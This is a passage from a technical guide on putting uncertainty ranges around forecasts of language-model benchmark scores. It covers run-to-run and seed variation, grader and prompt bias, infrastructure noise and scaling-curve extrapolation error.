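The other is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely, and after $S$ correct answers out of $n$ the distribution of the true accuracy is

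$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+n-S)$$

The Bayesian interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. For 15 out of 15, the Wilson method gives 79.6% to 100% and the Bayesian method gives 79.4% to 99.8%. An older method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be too wide (78.2% to 100% here). The choice of method hardly matters for a score of 70% on 198 questions, where the Wilson interval is 63.3% to 76.0% and the usual interval is 63.6% to 76.4%.

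For related questions, Bowyer and colleagues let each group $t$ have its own accuracy, drawn from $\text{Beta}(d\theta, d(1-\theta))$, where $\theta$ is the overall accuracy and $d$ controls how similar the groups are. The number of correct answers in a group of $N_t$ questions then follows a beta-binomial distribution,

$$Y_t \sim \text{BetaBin}(N_t,\; d\theta,\; d(1-\theta))$$

and a short computer simulation finds the values of $\theta$ that fit the results. In their tests, this was the only method that had the right coverage at every size. Miller's clustered standard errors covered too little when the benchmark was small. To compare two models, they suggest drawing many values from each model's Beta distribution and taking percentiles of the differences. A paired version can be narrower, but needs more code.

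These are confidence intervals for accuracy on questions of the same kind. They suit the past scores that go into a forecast, but they are too wide to show how much a score would vary on a fixed set of questions. To estimate that variation, a forecaster can simulate the test using an estimate of $x_i$ for each question. On a fixed test of 15 problems with answering noise of 0.08, the standard error for one attempt is 7.3 points, and the possible scores are 6.7 points apart. Such a range is probably clearer when stated as a number of problems solved.

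### How much scores vary between identical runs

Agents have more chances to make a mistake than models that answer a question in one go. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in a different harness, averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

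Applying $p(1-p)/n$ to the same scores gives standard errors of 2.2 and 1.9 points. Answering noise therefore made up about a quarter of the total variance for Devstral-2 and about half for Qwen3-32B, so the 38% in the running example is realistic. These shares are rough because, with ten runs, the true standard deviation could be 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

The noise comes from tasks that an agent solves only some of the time. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, solved 52.9% of tasks in at least one of five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, and that small early differences lead to different strategies. Scores on long tasks can vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software,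 one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs with the same starting state.

Scores still vary between runs when the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, is set to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable word and give the same answer, but computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how the hardware divides up the work and which other requests it processes at the same time. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which then affects the rest of the answer. At temperature zero, Bjarnason and colleagues still measured a standard deviation of 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B in the same harness, no lower than before. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of up to nine points from these rounding differences.

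Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the benchmark measures. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller had already advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can turn randomness in a model's answers into differences between questions, which rerunning the questions can't remove.

Hardware effects mostly act as random noise, so repeated runs measure them along with the rest of the answering noise. But repeated runs on one system can't reveal a constant difference between that system and another company's.

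### Errors that repetition does not remove

Other parts of the test setup shift the score in the same direction on every run. This is statistical bias, and averaging even a thousand runs does not reduce it.

Prompt wording, for example, can change a score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings on the knowledge test MMLU and got accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. Messing also cites two studies that found much larger effects. Sclar and colleagues (2024) found a 76-point spread from formatting alone, and Romanou and colleagues (2026) attributed nearly half of the variance in performance to changes in the input that preserve its meaning. The 76-point spread is an extreme case, and a forecaster would need to test a few prompts on a new benchmark before assuming either that figure or MMLU's 1.4 points.

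If the forecast target specifies the prompt, and the past scores behind the forecast used the same one, most of this bias cancels. If someone else will choose the prompt, that choice adds uncertainty that more attempts can't reduce. A 1.4-point spread in scores from four prompts suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Combining this with the 0.7 points of answering noise from eight attempts gives √(0.7² + 0.7²), or 1.0 point. Eighty attempts would lower the total only to about 0.7 points.

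AI graders can add far more noise. Many benchmarks use another language model to mark open-ended answers, and a lenient grader raises scores every time it is used. Messing had three AI graders mark 141 responses from a safety benchmark, AILuminate. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated markings of the same response by the same grader accounted for less than 0.5%. In this study and another on political content, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% too small.

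Adding questions doesn't remove the grader's bias. It narrows the usual interval around a score that still includes that bias, so the interval contains the true score less often. Averaging over several graders does help. Messing projects that using three graders and three prompts would cut the standard error on the safety benchmark by 49%, at nine times the cost. A forecaster who can't influence the grading should name the grader in the forecast target and treat a change of grader as a new benchmark.

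Answer extraction, the step in which a program finds the final answer in the model's text, works the same way. If the program can't match "1/2" to the "0.5" in the answer key, it marks that answer wrong on every attempt. Wang lists answer extraction among the sources of noise but doesn't measure its size. Faulty tasks have a similar effect, as corrections to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench (2026) show. Version 2.1 changed 28 tasks, and several that no model had ever solved then had pass rates above zero. Because every attempt at an unsolvable task fails, the task has no answering noise, and a broken benchmark can therefore look very precise.

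Agent infrastructure produces both kinds of error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail under the strictest limit, often because the system shut a task down after a brief spike in memory use, and 0.5% with no limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, most of the runs saved from infrastructure errors would have failed anyway, and the score didn't change by more than chance. Beyond that, the extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large software packages. The score rose 6 points in total from the strictest limit to no limit. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

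The brief spikes are mostly random, so averaging more runs reduces the variation they cause, though frequent shutdowns also lower the average. The memory limit is a fixed bias, and the forecaster should specify it in the target. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they didn't measure the effect. Ten runs in one afternoon would share whatever bias that afternoon had, so spreading them over several days is better.

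Benchmark maintainers can remove some of these errors, but the fixes change the scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task so that they rarely run out of time. It also repairs 19 tasks and drops eight, two of them because every current model solved them on all five attempts. Forecasters can now use its version numbers to check which old scores are still usable. When the first number changes, models need to run the benchmark again. When the second changes, existing answers need to be regraded, and when only the third changes, the scores stay the same.

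## Measuring how much scores vary between training runs

Two models trained with the same recipe get different scores, even on a benchmark where the models' answers involve no randomness. Researchers usually study this variation between training runs with multiple-choice questions. The grading program picks the option the model gives the highest probability, so a finished model gets almost exactly the same score every time it is tested, and any larger gap between two models' scores comes from training.

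Two training runs with different seeds start from different weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and use different batches of text at each step. Each step changes the weights by an amount that depends on their current values and on the texts in that batch, so small differences between the runs can grow. The runs usually end up predicting text about equally well, but with different weights. When two answers to a question have nearly the same probability, the difference in weights can determine which one is more probable.

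Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) analysed fifty training runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how often two seeds chose the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models had just begun to give non-random answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Overall accuracy was similar across nearly all the seeds, so two models with the same score can disagree on many individual questions.

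### The spread on single benchmarks

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the spread in larger models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture on 210 billion tokens (words or parts of words), keeping the data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. They saved each model at 21 points during training, took the standard deviation across the ten runs at each point, and averaged the results. The models are weak by current standards, averaging 4% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but the differences between benchmarks are still informative.

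Madaan and colleagues note that the standard deviation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for a single model. This comparison makes seeds look less important than they are, because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, while the seed figure is one standard deviation. The table divides their intervals by 1.96 to put both on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds | Ordinary standard error | Ratio |
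|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 0.4 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 0.5 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
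| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 1.6 |

The ratio can help show which answers change between seeds. If a new seed changes the answers to individual questions independently, and the model gets question $i$ right on a share $q_i$ of seeds, the variance of the score is the average of $q_i(1-q_i)$ divided by the number of questions. That average can't exceed $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average score, so the ratio can't exceed 1. A ratio of about one half, as on most of these tests, is consistent with seeds that disagree mainly on questions the model could easily get either right or wrong.

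A ratio of 1.6 needs another explanation. Results on many questions must change together from run to run, and adding more questions of the same kind won't average that out. On standard MMLU, the models had to choose a letter and scored no better than chance, so the runs may differ in which letter they favour. A model that usually picks "C" scores close to the share of questions whose answer is C, and favouring another letter could change its score. This is a guess, but it fits the ratio of only 0.5 on the same questions in the cloze format, which compares the texts of the answers instead of their letters.

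In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a 1.3B model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores moved by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), 3 on BoolQ (yes/no questions) and 1 to 3 on similar tests. Tasks where the model had to write an answer varied more, by 8 or 9 points on two that involve finding information in a document. Substantial variation remained when Allen-Zhu kept the data and its order fixed and changed only the initial weights. These figures are swings rather than standard deviations. Eight draws from a normal distribution span about 2.85 standard deviations on average, so if the swings are gaps between the best and worst seeds, 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 and 9 points to about 3.2.

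Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found less variation with a 3B model in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained it on 21 billion tokens with three seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the data order. The standard deviations ranged from 0.2 points on PIQA to 1.0 on the science test OpenBookQA. Each score was an average over six checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), which reduces noise compared with using a single final score.

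### Why averages over many benchmarks vary less

The overall averages for those three 3B runs were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.25 points. An average is steadier than its parts because a seed that is lucky on one benchmark is often unlucky on another. A table in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), shows this for three runs of a 1.6B model on ten benchmarks, four of which appear here:

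| Benchmark | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 36.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of all ten | 55.7 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 0.1 |

Run 1 did best on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy but worst on HellaSwag. If the benchmarks vary independently, the standard deviation of an average of $k$ benchmarks is

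$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_k^2}$$

The ten standard deviations in the full table give 0.16 points, close to the measured 0.1. When benchmarks are correlated, averaging helps less. For equal standard deviations $s$ and a correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the formula becomes

$$s_{\text{avg}} = s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

The average of ten benchmarks has a standard deviation of 0.32$s$ if the correlation between scores is zero and 0.61$s$ if it is 0.3. Ten coding tests would probably be much more correlated than this mixture of science, common sense and reading, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every average is as stable as this one.

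The three runs also share the first 90% of their training, because Gao and colleagues took one partly trained model and finished it three times on different data. Their standard deviation of 0.1 therefore leaves out variation from the initial weights and from most of the data order. Yamaguchi and colleagues found a larger standard deviation, 0.25, across fully separate runs, but with three runs in each study, chance could easily explain the difference. Perhaps more surprisingly, differences in the last tenth of training moved scores on single benchmarks by up to 1.7 points.

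### Estimating the spread from a few runs

Three runs are a common budget, and they say very little about the true standard deviation $\sigma$. If scores follow a normal distribution and the measured standard deviation is $s$, the quantity $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs, that is the distribution of the sum of two squared standard normal variables, which has a simple form:

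$$P\left(\frac{2s^2}{\sigma^2} > x\right) = e^{-x/2}$$

The middle 95% of this distribution runs from $-2\ln 0.975$, or 0.051, to $-2\ln 0.025$, or 7.38. Solving for $\sigma$ at each end gives

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}} < \sigma < s\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.051}}$$

so the true standard deviation lies between about 0.5 and 6.3 times the measured one. More runs help quickly at first:

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one (95%) | Half-width of a 95% prediction interval, in measured standard deviations |
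|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.1 |

The last column uses Student's t, so it already accounts for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. A forecaster who multiplies the standard deviation by 6.3 to be safe and then applies the 5.0 counts that uncertainty twice.

Going from three runs to ten is expensive, but a lab that has run a few seeds at several model sizes can pool them. Each group of $n_j$ runs contributes its own variance, weighted by its degrees of freedom:

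$$s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{\sum_j (n_j - 1)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j (n_j - 1)}$$

Pooling the variance from three seeds at each of five sizes gives ten degrees of freedom. The true standard deviation lies between 0.7 and 1.75 times the pooled one, and the half-width of a 95% prediction interval around a three-run mean falls from 5.0 standard deviations to 2.6. Pooling works only if the spread is about the same at every size. Madaan and colleagues offer indirect support for this assumption, since the spread between their seeds stayed roughly constant as scores rose during training. A lab that sees the spread grow or shrink steadily with size should extrapolate that trend instead of pooling.

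Pooling standard deviations across benchmarks reduces the risk that a few scores agree by chance and make the prediction interval too narrow. The three MMLU scores in Gao and colleagues' table differ from run to run by one question out of the 1,000 used per benchmark. Taken alone, they give a prediction interval of ±0.5 points, which is implausibly narrow. The pooled standard deviation for all ten benchmarks is 0.5 points, and with 20 degrees of freedom the interval becomes ±1.2 points. Even that is probably a little narrow, since all ten benchmarks test the same three models and so provide less independent information than 20 degrees of freedom suggests. If the benchmarks differ in size, the forecaster should divide each standard deviation by that benchmark's ordinary standard error before pooling, then multiply the pooled value by the standard error of the benchmark being forecast.

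*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces another method, the Multi-Bootstrap, and applies it to 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, each trained with a different seed. The method randomly samples both the seeds and the test questions, with replacement, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval for the average over all seeds, which is too narrow to use as a range for the next run's score. The method also works poorly with three seeds, because they allow only ten different combinations, none with an average outside the range of the original scores.

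### Using neighbouring checkpoints instead of seeds

Estimating noise from checkpoints takes much less compute than training extra models, since a lab saves checkpoints anyway. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Signal and Noise* by training ten 1B-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared the spread in scores between these models with the spread over the last checkpoints of a single run. The two spreads were closely correlated, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. A benchmark whose score varies a lot between checkpoints is therefore likely to vary a lot between seeds too.

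A high correlation doesn't mean that the spread between checkpoints equals the spread between seeds, though. If the first were half the second on every benchmark, R² would still be 1. On ARC-Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of a 1B run covered a range of 1.7 points. If those scores were independent normal draws, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, half of what Madaan and colleagues measured between seeds with a different model.

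The spread between neighbouring checkpoints can understate the variation between training runs because the checkpoints share nearly all their training, or overstate it because the model is still improving. In Gao and colleagues' main run, the last three checkpoints scored 62.8, 60.6 and 64.8% on CommonsenseQA, a standard deviation of 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 between the three finished runs. On Social IQA, the checkpoints varied less than a third as much as the runs. Each spread comes from only three scores, so the mismatch may be partly due to chance.

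A forecaster can reduce both problems. Fitting a straight line through the last 20 or 30 checkpoint scores and measuring the scatter around it removes most of the effect of steady improvement. To correct for the shared training, the lab can train a small model with a few different seeds, divide the spread between seeds by the spread between checkpoints, and multiply the large model's checkpoint spread by that ratio. This assumes that the ratio doesn't change with model size, which nobody can check without training the large model more than once.

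Checkpoint noise also matters because a developer usually releases one particular checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a scaling-law forecast can have an error smaller than this noise only by luck. Yamaguchi and colleagues show that a single checkpoint can be misleading. They measured how a change in training affected scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, in twelve settings. In half of them, using the final checkpoint instead of the six-checkpoint average reversed the conclusion about whether the change helped.

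If the forecast target is the final checkpoint's score, the tolerance range should include the noise in that score. The standard deviation of final-checkpoint scores across several seeds already includes this noise, but a standard deviation calculated from checkpoint averages, like the 0.25 points for the 3B model, leaves most of it out.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training also adds variation, which can be larger than any in the pretraining studies. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Alibaba model to reason in Greek. They repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, which changed the starting values of the added weights and the order of the data. On 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and the chi-square calculation gives a range of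 2.3 to 27.7 points for the true value.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they give as ±3.4 points. The ±3.4 looks like a 95% range, so the standard error would be about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about 2.5 times that. They ran this test only after spending several weeks building five more sets of training data to raise the score, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Some other properties varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words.

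Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a reward reinforces its successful attempts, could be more sensitive to the seed than ordinary fine-tuning because the model produces its own training data. A model can improve at a certain kind of problem through reward only if it happens to solve one during training, and solving one early gives it more time to improve. Allen-Zhu warns that reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell real gains from training luck, but doesn't measure the effect.

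Reinforcement learning could also reduce some of the variation. In the fine-tuning runs, the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41% depending on the seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later used reinforcement learning to cut this share from 24% to 2.5% in a related model. If it does the same for any seed, runs that differ mainly in formatting would have closer scores. Whether reinforcement learning adds more variation than it removes probably depends on the task, so a lab should measure it.

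To separate the two stages, a lab can train several base models and post-train each one several times. The variance between post-trained versions of the same base model estimates $\sigma_{\text{post}}^2$. With $b$ versions per base model, the variance between the base models' average scores estimates

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2}{b}$$

from which the lab can work out $\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2$. If the base model in a forecast already exists, its pretraining luck is fixed and only the post-training part belongs in the range. If it doesn't, the two variances add.

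### When a normal distribution fails

The three Greek models also show that a mean and prediction interval can describe scores poorly when the scores fall into separate groups. Their mean is 73.8%, but none of them scored within 2 points of it. The normal formula gives a 95% prediction interval of ±22 points, or 52% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use. Most of the low-scoring model's shortfall was on logic questions, where it got 35.6%, compared with 56.2% and 54.0% for the others. It also failed most often to give its answer in the requested form.

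If a share $q$ of runs acquires a skill and the rest don't, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2 + q(1-q)\,d^2$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation within each group and $d$ is the gap between the groups' average scores. Suppose 80% of runs score about 75%, 20% score about 65%, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 point. The overall standard deviation is 4.1 points, and a normal 95% range would be 65% to 81%. Almost no run would score in the top 4 points of that range or in the middle of the gap. A better forecast gives an 80% chance of a score between 73% and 77% and a 20% chance of one between 63% and 67%.

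Estimating $q$ is difficult. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three fails this way, but one failure in three runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one run in ten fails, three runs will all succeed 73% of the time, and a lab would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Some failures are visible during training as spikes in the loss. Van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs, both at the largest size, and only those two runs had loss spikes. They counted a run as an outlier if it was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This rule can miss failures because bad runs also increase the standard deviation. If two runs in ten fail equally badly, each is only 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. It is safer to plot the individual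 scores, look at separate skills as well as the total, and check the loss curves.

Skills that appear suddenly can split scores from different seeds in the same way. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13B model whose score on standard MMLU stayed near chance until about 800 billion tokens and then jumped. They trained only one model of this size, so their results don't show how much the timing of the jump varies between seeds. If it does vary, runs that end near that point will fall into two groups, those that have jumped and those that haven't. As models get larger, more runs will jump before training ends, so the average score across seeds can rise smoothly even though each run's score jumps. A forecaster with one run per size would see a sudden improvement at a model size that depends partly on luck.

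### Models that a developer trains only once

Only the developer of a frontier model can measure this variation directly, and even the developer usually has just one pretraining run. The pretraining seed studies described here cover models of up to 7 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that large batches (more text per training step) should reduce the randomness in each correction, which is a reason to expect less variation between runs of frontier models. Longer post-training increases variation, and there is too little evidence to say which effect is larger.

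An outside forecaster can start from the ratios in the 7B study. For a model that scores 70% on 198 questions, half the ordinary standard error is 1.6 points, which seems a reasonable standard deviation for pretraining alone. For a heavily post-trained model, the full standard error of 3.3 points is a safer default. For an average over about ten varied benchmarks, the standard deviation should be much smaller, perhaps 0.3 points before post-training. The developer can get a better estimate by measuring the checkpoint noise of the actual run and scaling it using small models trained with different seeds.

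Developers also intervene in training and choose which model to release. They may go back to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike, which makes the worst outcomes less likely, or post-train several candidates and release the best. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.5 above. With a standard deviation of 3 points, choosing the best of ten on the benchmark itself would raise the expected score by almost 5 points. A forecaster who expects this kind of selection should raise the centre of the range as well as adjust its width.

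## Putting a range around an extrapolated scaling curve

Extrapolation error arises when a forecaster extends a curve from pilot runs (small models trained to forecast a larger one of the same design) to a model with far more compute. Repeating tests and training runs doesn't measure this error. Part of it comes from fitting the curve to only a few pilot runs, and a forecaster can calculate that part. The rest comes from choosing a curve of the wrong shape, and the forecaster can't put a limit on it from the pilot runs alone.

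### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give a typical two-stage forecast. They trained 16 pilots with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and forecast how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would score on eight multiple-choice tests. The first stage predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

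$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The loss here is the task loss, which measures how improbable the correct answers are under the model, per byte of text. $E$ is the floor, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Training compute is about $6ND$, so if $D$ grows in proportion to $N$, a single term in compute can roughly replace the second and third terms.

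The second stage converts the loss into a score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}}$$

The score from guessing is $b$, and the highest possible score is $a + b$. The score is halfway between them when the loss is $L_0$. The steepness $k$ is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

On a test where guessing scores nothing and a perfect score is possible, this curve is a straight line on the logit scale, the log of the odds of a correct answer:

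$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = k(L - L_0)$$

An error of $\delta$ in the loss therefore moves the logit by $k\delta$ everywhere on the curve, but it moves the score by about $p(1-p)\,k\delta$, which depends on where the model is on the curve. An error of 0.3 on the logit scale moves a 50% score by about 7.5 points and a 95% score by about 1.4. The range is also lopsided near the top, where an error of 0.3 in either direction around 95% gives a range of 93.4% to 96.2%. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, the curve is steepest at 62.5%, and the same error there moves the score by 5.6 points.

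The second stage has its own errors, which can add to those of the first or cancel them. For the 7B model, Bhagia and colleagues' predictions on ARC-Challenge were off by 7.0% for the loss and 16.9% for the score. On CommonsenseQA, they were off by 11.7% for the loss but only 4.2% for the score.

Simulation is the simplest way to combine the stages. The forecaster draws a plausible first-stage curve, reads off the loss and adds random scatter, then does the same with a plausible second-stage curve to get a score. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores form a 95% range. Adding the two stages' ranges would make the result too wide, since independent errors of ±0.3 and ±0.2 on the logit scale combine to ±0.36 rather than ±0.5. Using only the second stage's range would make the result too narrow, because that range leaves out the uncertainty in the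 loss.

### The standard formula

Fitting software usually reports a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ with the parameters, which contains the uncertainty of each parameter and how the errors in different parameters go together. The variance of a new result around the forecast is then approximately

$$\text{Var} = g^{\top}\Sigma\, g + \sigma^2$$

where $g$ lists how much the predicted loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual results around the curve. The range is the forecast plus or minus $t$ times the square root of this variance.

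The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ strongly affect the width of the range. In one fit to 240 language models, the data constant $B$ had a standard error of 62% of its value. The exponent $\beta$ had a standard error of 0.02, and a change of that size alone changes the data term by about 66% at 100 billion tokens. The curve still fits the data closely, because a larger $B$ goes with a larger $\beta$ and the two errors mostly cancel. A forecaster who varied the parameters independently would get a range many times too wide.

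If the floor $E$ is known, the log of the excess loss $L - E$ is a straight line in the log of compute, and the formula becomes the one for ordinary regression:

$$\pm\, t\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

Here $x$ is log compute, $x_0$ is its value for the target, and $s$ is the scatter of the pilots around the line. The last term grows with the target's distance from the pilots, because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more the further the line extends.

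Suppose a lab trains six pilot models, evenly spaced on a log scale from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20.5}$ operations. The floor is 0.5, the results scatter by 1% of the excess loss (the loss above the floor), and the forecast loss at $10^{22.5}$ operations is 0.9. The table gives the 95% prediction interval as a percentage of the excess loss, first with the floor known and then with the floor estimated from the six runs.

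| Compute relative to the largest pilot | Floor known | Floor estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | ±3.4% | ±4.3% |
| 10× | ±4.2% | ±12% |
| 100× | ±5.3% | ±27% |
| 1,000× | ±6.4% | ±51% |

If $k$ is −14 and the forecast score is 50%, the range at 100× is 43% to 57% with a known floor and 18% to 82% with an estimated one. The pilot runs can't determine the floor because very different floors fit them almost equally well. Lowering the floor from 0.5 to 0.3 and adjusting the slope changes the predicted pilot losses by less than 0.007, which is within their scatter, but it lowers the forecast loss by 0.025 and raises the forecast score to 59%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) draws the narrower kind of band and states that it holds only if the floor and the power law are correct. Readers of other forecasts need to know whether the range treats the floor as known or estimated.

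Adding a larger pilot run narrows the range more than almost any other change. A seventh run at $10^{21.5}$ operations, a tenth of the target's compute, cuts the ±27% to ±7.7%. Experiments also suggest that pilots with far less compute than the target are of little use. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) forecast how often a 12B model would solve school mathematics problems, using only models trained with less compute. The fitted parameters stabilized only once the fit included models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute.

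The standard formula also treats the curve as linear in its parameters, which fails when the parameters are very uncertain. In the example, it gives a 95% interval of −0.16 to 1.16 for the floor. A loss can't be negative, and the floor can't be above 1.13, the expected loss of the largest pilot. When an interval includes impossible values like these, the forecaster should use simulation or a Bayesian method instead.

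### Why the scatter has to stay in

The $\sigma^2$ in the formula is easy to leave out because many programs draw a band for the curve alone. With six pilots and a known floor, leaving it out matters little, narrowing the range at 100× from ±5.3% to ±4.5%. The omission becomes serious with more data. If the lab trained 100 models at each of the six sizes, the band for the curve would shrink to ±0.3%, but the next large model's loss would still scatter by 1% around the curve. The 95% band would then contain that loss only about 24% of the time.

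This is the same mistake as reporting a confidence interval for a single run. The scatter already includes the pilot runs' seed variation and answering noise, so a forecaster who adds those separately counts them twice. The large model's score may vary by a different amount, though, and a forecaster can't tell that from the curve fit.

### The bootstrap and the Chinchilla dispute

The bootstrap replaces the covariance formula with repeated fitting. The forecaster draws $n$ runs at random, with replacement, from the $n$ pilots, fits the curve again and records its prediction for the target. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the predictions shows how much the forecast depends on which runs the lab happened to get. This works for any curve, including one strongly nonlinear in its parameters, but it assumes that the runs are independent and numerous enough to represent the possible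 results.

Six pilot runs are too few for resampling. A third of the resamples leave out the largest model, and a quarter contain at most three different runs, which a curve with three parameters can usually match exactly. A better method for small sets is to keep all six model sizes, add simulated noise to the fitted losses and refit the curve. The noise should be larger than the raw residuals, because a flexible curve fits the noise in its data as well as the trend. With six runs and three parameters, the residuals understate the true scatter by about 30%.

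Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent. Bhagia and colleagues fitted their second stage to about 1,400 checkpoints from 16 runs. Resampling individual checkpoints would treat them as 1,400 separate experiments and make the range too narrow, so a forecaster should resample whole runs and refit both stages each time.

The spread of the refitted curves doesn't include the scatter of new results around the curve, so Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn against using it as a prediction interval. To get one, the forecaster has to add a random residual to each bootstrap prediction.

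A bootstrap can also fail because of the fitting software, as it did for the best-known scaling law, now usually called the Chinchilla scaling law. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the two-term loss formula to more than 400 models, mainly to find how a lab should divide compute between model size and data. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.454, with a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. They used the results to train Chinchilla, a 70B model.

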